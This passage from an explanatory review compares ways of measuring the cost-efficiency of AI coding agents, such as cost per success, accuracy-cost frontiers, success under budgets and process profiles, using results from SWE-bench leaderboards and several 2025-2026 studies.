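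### Agents that stop wasting once told to

If an instruction lowers an agent's cost without lowering its resolve rate, the agent could already solve the tasks with less work. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore capable of avoiding much of its waste in Mini-SWE-agent.

This does not show that the agent had misunderstood the user. None of the seven instructions explains what the user wants or what a token costs, and most of them teach a method. An agent that learns to save test output to a file has a better technique for the same objective. Only the seventh is close to a stopping rule, and it is the one that might have saved the Django run, where the agent used up its steps without resolving its doubt about the tests.

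A competent agent should arguably not need such advice to avoid exact repeats, which hardly any user would want. It may need advice about additional checks, because some users do want them and the agent often cannot know how serious a mistake would be. The developers of a harness may also have already decided how much effort the agent spends. Weinberger and Hozez tested Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek's harness, which requested intensive reasoning on every call. Adding an efficiency policy reduced cost by 23 percent on five simple tasks, while adjusting the effort setting reduced it by 75 percent, and the agent solved every task either way. Most of that waste came from the harness's default effort setting.

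The actions an agent drops can show whether it understands the objective. If it does, it should drop the least useful checks when each action counts more against it. On the ambiguous task, Sonnet 5 instead skipped the requirements file, which was probably the most valuable thing it could have read. It followed the instruction to stop early without considering what it would miss.

A stronger test would vary the penalty for each check and the value of success, then see whether the agent's behavior changes in the right direction. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) comes close to this in three simple settings that penalize exploration. Neither prompted agents nor agents trained with reinforcement learning made the best choices, but they balanced the penalty against performance better when the method led them to reason explicitly about both the penalty and uncertainty. An agent that has been told the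 penalty may therefore still need help weighing it against the value of success.

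## How counting cost changes the assessment of agents

A developer choosing between agents must decide whether a higher chance of success is worth the extra cost, much as an agent must when deciding whether to run one more check. Most benchmarks leave cost out of the score, so they would rate the two Claude Code runs in the first section equally, although one made about three times as many calls as the other.

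*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argued early on that evaluations of agents must control for cost. The team ran agents from several papers five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and plotted average accuracy against average cost. Such a chart shows when an agent gains a little accuracy for a lot of money. Researchers now use four main kinds of measure, and each favors a different kind of agent.

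| Measure | Definition | What it rewards | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per success | Average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate | Cheap attempts, even if many fail | Tasks the agent never solves |
| Accuracy–cost frontier | The agents for which no rival is both at least as accurate and cheaper | The lowest cost at each level of accuracy | How little separates agents on and off the frontier |
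| Success under a budget | Share of tasks solved before a limit on money, tokens or time | Quick successes | Spending on failed attempts |
| Process profile | How often the agent searches, reads, edits, tests and repeats itself | Nothing by itself | Price and results |

### Cost per success

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) takes its measure from the economics of production, which studies how cheaply a producer can make a unit of output, and treats a correct solution as the unit. A model that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R independent attempts on average, so the average cost of a correct solution is the cost of one attempt divided by R. If each attempt costs $1 and half of them succeed, a correct solution costs $2 on average.

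Erol and colleagues also include a human expert among the options and take the cheapest option for each problem. On AIME 2024, a set of hard mathematics contest problems, the expected cost was $14.01 per problem when the options were the expert and GPT-4o. With o3-mini in place of GPT-4o, the expected cost fell to $2.03. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the cheapest option. Techniques such as majority voting, in which a model answers several times and submits its most common answer, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

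None of these problems required an agent, but researchers have since applied the measure to coding agents. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of the economics of reasoning effort, cites it. Hu and colleagues report cost-of-pass for every agent they tested, and Weinberger and Hozez use the same ratio as their final measure of efficiency.

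Cost per success means something different for a whole benchmark than for a single task. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt, always solves one task and never solves another. Its average cost divided by its average success rate is $2 per success. But solving the first task costs $1, and the cost of solving the second is infinite because no number of attempts will solve it. Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this, but in ordinary work a developer may have to review each patch.

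### Success under a fixed budget

Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, measured how quickly agents reach their successes. For every budget from zero to a cap, they counted the tasks an agent had solved within that budget, and they took the average over all these budgets. The caps were 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of model time and 30 minutes of local computation. If B is the cap, N the number of tasks and cᵢ the amount the agent used on solved task i, the score works out as

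score = (1/N) × Σ over solved tasks max(0, 1 − cᵢ/B)

A task solved with a tenth of the budget adds 0.9 to the sum, and a task solved with half of it adds 0.5. A failed task adds nothing, whether the agent gave up at once or used the whole budget.

The team tested five harnesses with three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3-32B, the most successful model.

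| Harness | Resolve rate | Token score | Dollar score | Model-time score | Local-computation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | 34.0 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
| SWE-agent | 28.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 27.7 |
| Agentless-Mini | 28.0 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 27.2 | 28.0 |

Agentless ranks first on success, tokens and dollars but third on both measures of time. It follows a fixed procedure that creates several candidate patches and tests them, which took about 12 minutes of local computation per task. A company with a tight budget could reasonably choose a different harness from a developer who is waiting for the result. The models are old and a single task changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the method of comparison is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

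Fan and colleagues also found "expensive failures". When SWE-agent used GPT-4o-mini, an unresolved attempt used over four times as many resources as a successful one. Their scores largely exclude this waste because failed attempts add nothing to the sum. Cost per success includes it because the total cost covers every attempt.

A plot of success rate against token limit can also show whether an agent failed because it ran out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for agents on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. One model reached its limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts, but substantially higher limits hardly raised its success rate, so an unproductive strategy was a more likely cause of its failures than the limit.

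### One set of results, several rankings

The study by Hu and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Before they tried to reduce waste, they ran each of their four combinations of harness and model three times on 200 tasks from Verified. The figures below are back-calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| | Resolve rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Tokens per success |
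|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | $0.46 | $0.61 | 4.2 million |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | $0.55 | $0.73 | 1.2 million |
| Mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | $0.64 | $0.88 | 1.5 million |
| Mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 67.2% | $0.12 | $0.17 | 2.5 million |

MiniMax-M3 ranks first by success, and Claude Code ranks first by tokens per success. Qwen-3.5 Plus ranks last by success but first by cost per success. The order by cost per success is the same on the 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a success cost about $0.30 with Qwen, $1.45 with MiniMax-M3, $1.66 with Claude Code and $2.10 with Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent.

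Qwen won because its tokens were cheap, even though it worked wastefully. On the original 300 tasks, flagged actions accounted for 22.75 percent of its cost, the largest share. In the same harness, it used 1.6 times as many tokens per success as Sonnet 4.6, but each token cost about an eighth as much on average.

Repetition matters more in the comparison of the two harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 costs 15 cents more per success in Mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code. If the flagged shares from the 300 tasks also hold here, subtracting the flagged cost would reduce that gap to less than 2 cents. Doing the same for the other two models would leave Qwen at about 13 cents and MiniMax-M3 at 48, so Qwen would still be cheaper.

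Instructions can also change how agents rank on cost. With the seven instructions that Hu and colleagues wrote, the cost per success fell to 51 cents for Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent, 53 cents for MiniMax-M3 and 64 cents for Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent went from the most expensive of the three to the cheapest with the same model and tools.

Only Qwen and MiniMax-M3 are on the accuracy–cost frontier. Claude Code misses it because MiniMax-M3 was cheaper and solved one more task out of 600 attempts. Two more successes would have put Claude Code on the frontier, so whether an agent is on it is a crude measure by itself. *AI Agents That Matter* refines the frontier by including mixtures of agents. A developer can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another, and so get any combination of accuracy and cost on the line between them. Dividing tasks equally at random between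 Qwen and MiniMax-M3 would resolve about 71 percent at 29 cents per attempt. A new agent that resolved 70 percent for 35 cents would be worse than this mixture, although neither Qwen nor MiniMax-M3 alone would be both cheaper and more accurate than it.

### Leaderboards that publish cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) was the most systematic attempt to put cost on a public leaderboard. The team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

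Princeton University's *HAL* site lists each agent's cost next to its accuracy. Using SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both resolved 68 percent of the tasks on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but Opus cost $1,351 and Sonnet cost $506. The leading entries date from 2025 because the team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

SWE-rebench, which uses recent GitHub issues to limit contamination, reports tokens per problem and the standard error of its scores. AI Productivity published the top of the SWE-rebench table for issues from January and February 2026. The last column below is the cost per problem divided by the resolve rate.

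| | Resolved at the first attempt | Resolved in at least one of five attempts | Cost per problem | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 70.2% | $1.12 | $1.72 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4% | 73.7% | $0.62 | $0.96 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 70.2% | $0.76 | $1.21 |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by 0.9 percentage points but costs 50 cents more per problem. Even if the lead is real, each additional success costs about $56.

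Success rates on Verified have since become too close to separate the best models. On September 1, 2026, the top three on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) were Claude Opus 5 with 97.0 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2. The gap between first and third is about four tasks out of 500, which flawed tests or memorized fixes could easily explain. Vals AI has archived the leaderboard, which also lists cost, tokens and time. Opus 5 averaged $1.29, 1.09 million tokens and just under ten minutes per task.

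Newer leaderboards report cost for longer or less artificial work. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that allows up to 20 hours per task, runs every model five times and publishes the average cost and time. All models run at maximum reasoning effort, so these figures may be a poor guide to their cost at a lower setting. Arena measures the price per task in sessions with real users and shows which models are most cost-efficient at each level of performance. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but users bring different tasks, so a difference in price is harder to attribute to the model than it would be on a fixed set of tasks.

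### What equal success rates hide

Two agents with the same success rate and a similar bill may still work very differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair used the same harness but different models, and their success rates on at least 50 shared tasks were within one percentage point of each other. The comparison covered six features of their work:

- the number of actions
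- the share of actions spent exploring and reading
- changes to files other than tests
- test runs
- failed actions repeated one after another
- the length of the unproductive tail

All 60 pairs of agents differed measurably on at least two features, and 58 differed on at least three. To find out how often chance alone would produce such differences, Badertdinov and Golubev split each agent's repeated runs into two halves and compared them. The halves differed on at least two features in 6.4 percent of splits and on at least three in 0.8 percent. The differences between agents therefore mostly reflect stable habits.

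A program could recognize agents by these habits. It used profiles of 111 agents, each made up of eight features that excluded success, token counts and the total number of actions. Given an agent's profile on one half of the code repositories, the program picked the same agent's profile on the other half 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for random guessing. The agents had not all attempted the same mix of tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

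Agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, but step counts can also differ widely between agents that solve the same task. Shu and colleagues describe an issue in the testing tool pytest that two agents resolved. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took 10 steps, none of which failed. OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49, including several rounds of failed actions and repairs. Both the model and the harness differed, so it is unclear from this case which was responsible. The step counts also don't establish which run was cheaper, because cost depends on token prices and context length as well.

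A process profile is most useful alongside figures for cost and success. If one agent runs more tests than another, costs more and succeeds equally often, the extra tests are a plausible place to save money. Without the cost and success figures, a developer cannot tell whether frequent testing is useful or wasteful.

### Token use across models and generations

Among the eight models that Bai and colleagues ran in OpenHands, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low token use. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on solved and unsolved tasks, so token use seems to depend heavily on how a model tends to work, at least within one harness.

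Two models can differ much more in dollar cost than in token use. nilenso's *Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) compared runs from October 2025 on 616 tasks that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted. Their success rates were close. On the median task, Sonnet 4.5 used 1.15 times as many tokens as GPT-5 but cost 6.33 times as much. Most of that cost gap must come from Sonnet 4.5's higher average price per token.

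This does not contradict the much larger token gap that Bai and colleagues found between the same two models. The benchmarks and harnesses differed, and a few very long runs raise an average much more than a median.

Newer models do not consistently take fewer actions. On the same 110 tasks in a generic harness, Badertdinov and Golubev recorded the following averages:

| Model family | Reasoning effort | Actions per run, from older to newer models |
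|---|---|---|
| GPT | Medium | 5.4: 24.4; 5.5: 24.2; 5.6 Sol: 12.8 |
| Claude Opus | High | 4.6: 47.2; 4.7: 42.8; 4.8: 33.2; 5: 47.6 |

Opus runs became shorter over two releases and then returned to their earlier length. The effort setting can matter as much as the model generation, since GPT-5.5 took 43.4 actions at extra-high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72 percent of its edits with short Python scripts, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.4. One script can change several places in the code, so part of the fall in actions may come from doing more in each call. Fewer calls still save money because the harness re-sends the context fewer times.

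*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines how spending relates to results on harder work. Its 500 tasks require knowledge from outside the repository or changes across much of it, such as adapting a project to a new version of a library. The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort and a prompt that encouraged web searches, scored 56.7 percent on average.

Several expensive combinations in *BeyondSWE* fell below the accuracy–cost frontier. Scores rose with token use at first, then leveled off or declined. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the longest runs spent their tokens on repeated exploration, irrelevant search results and failed repairs. But the curve compares different agents, so it does not show that any one of them would do worse with a larger token budget. The cheap combinations also scored somewhat lower. Chen and colleagues call Seed-Coder-2.0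 with web search competitive for its cost, but its score of 39.8 percent ranked seventh among the eight models in that setting, 9 points behind the best.

### Objections to counting cost

A ranking in dollars may last only until a provider changes its rates. In the example above, Qwen would lose first place if its price rose to 3.5 times its current level and the other prices stayed the same. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by listing cache writes, cache reads, uncached input and generated tokens separately, as Weinberger and Hozez recommend, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at new prices. A plain token count is not a neutral substitute, because models divide text into tokens differently and a token from a small model usually takes less computation than one from a large model.

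The costs listed on Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* don't account for the savings from caching. For the 50-call run in the first section, this would overstate the input cost about sevenfold. It would distort the comparison between short and long runs less, since doubling that run to 100 calls multiplies the input cost by 3.4 without a cache and by 3.0 with one.

Whether cached tokens count matters more for budgets, because two budgets of the same size can test quite different things. *SWE-Effi* counts all tokens toward its cap of 2 million, which the example run would reach after 54 calls. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also has a limit of 2 million tokens but counts only uncached ones. Under that rule, the same run could continue for roughly a thousand calls or more, if the model could handle such a long context.

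Bai and colleagues found that attempts at the same task sometimes differed 30-fold in tokens, so a single run is a poor basis for a cost estimate. Averages over hundreds of tasks are much steadier. In the example from Hu and colleagues, the order by cost is more certain than the success rates. With 200 tasks, a success rate of 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between first and third place. Qwen's cost per success is less than a third of the next lowest, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. SWE-rebench also warns against running an agent several times and reporting only its best result, which would overstate its success rate.

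An agent that usually fails can look efficient if its attempts are cheap. One that resolves 10 percent of tasks at 1 cent per attempt costs 10 cents per success, less than Qwen, and would also be on the frontier as the cheapest option. Runs that crash early can similarly make an agent look efficient, so Weinberger and Hozez ask researchers to report failures, retries and the rule for excluding runs.

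A fuller calculation puts a price on failure. Suppose an engineer finishes every task that the agent fails, at a cost of H. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the average total per task is

C + (1 − R) × H

With H at $20, the agent that resolves 10 percent no longer looks cheap. Its total is $18.01, compared with $6.68 for Qwen and $5.43 for MiniMax-M3.

One objection is that cost hardly matters for valuable tasks, and the same calculation partly supports it. At $20 per failure, the four combinations again rank in order of success rate, with MiniMax-M3 first and Qwen last. MiniMax-M3 becomes a better choice than Qwen once a failure costs more than about $4.30. Agarwal and colleagues also note that engineers' time, which their data on token spending at JetBrains leave out, is the larger cost.

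Agents near the top of a leaderboard often differ by only a point or two, so cost can determine which is the better choice even for fairly valuable work. On the SWE-rebench figures, Opus 4.6 is worth its higher price over GPT-5.2 only if a failure costs more than about $56. A cheaper agent can also make several attempts for the price of one by a more expensive agent. GPT-5.2 resolved 73.7 percent of the problems in at least one of five attempts, more than Opus 4.6 did with the same number. The extra attempts help a developer if a reliable test can identify the correct patch, but if an engineer has to read all five, the review may cost more than the savings on tokens.
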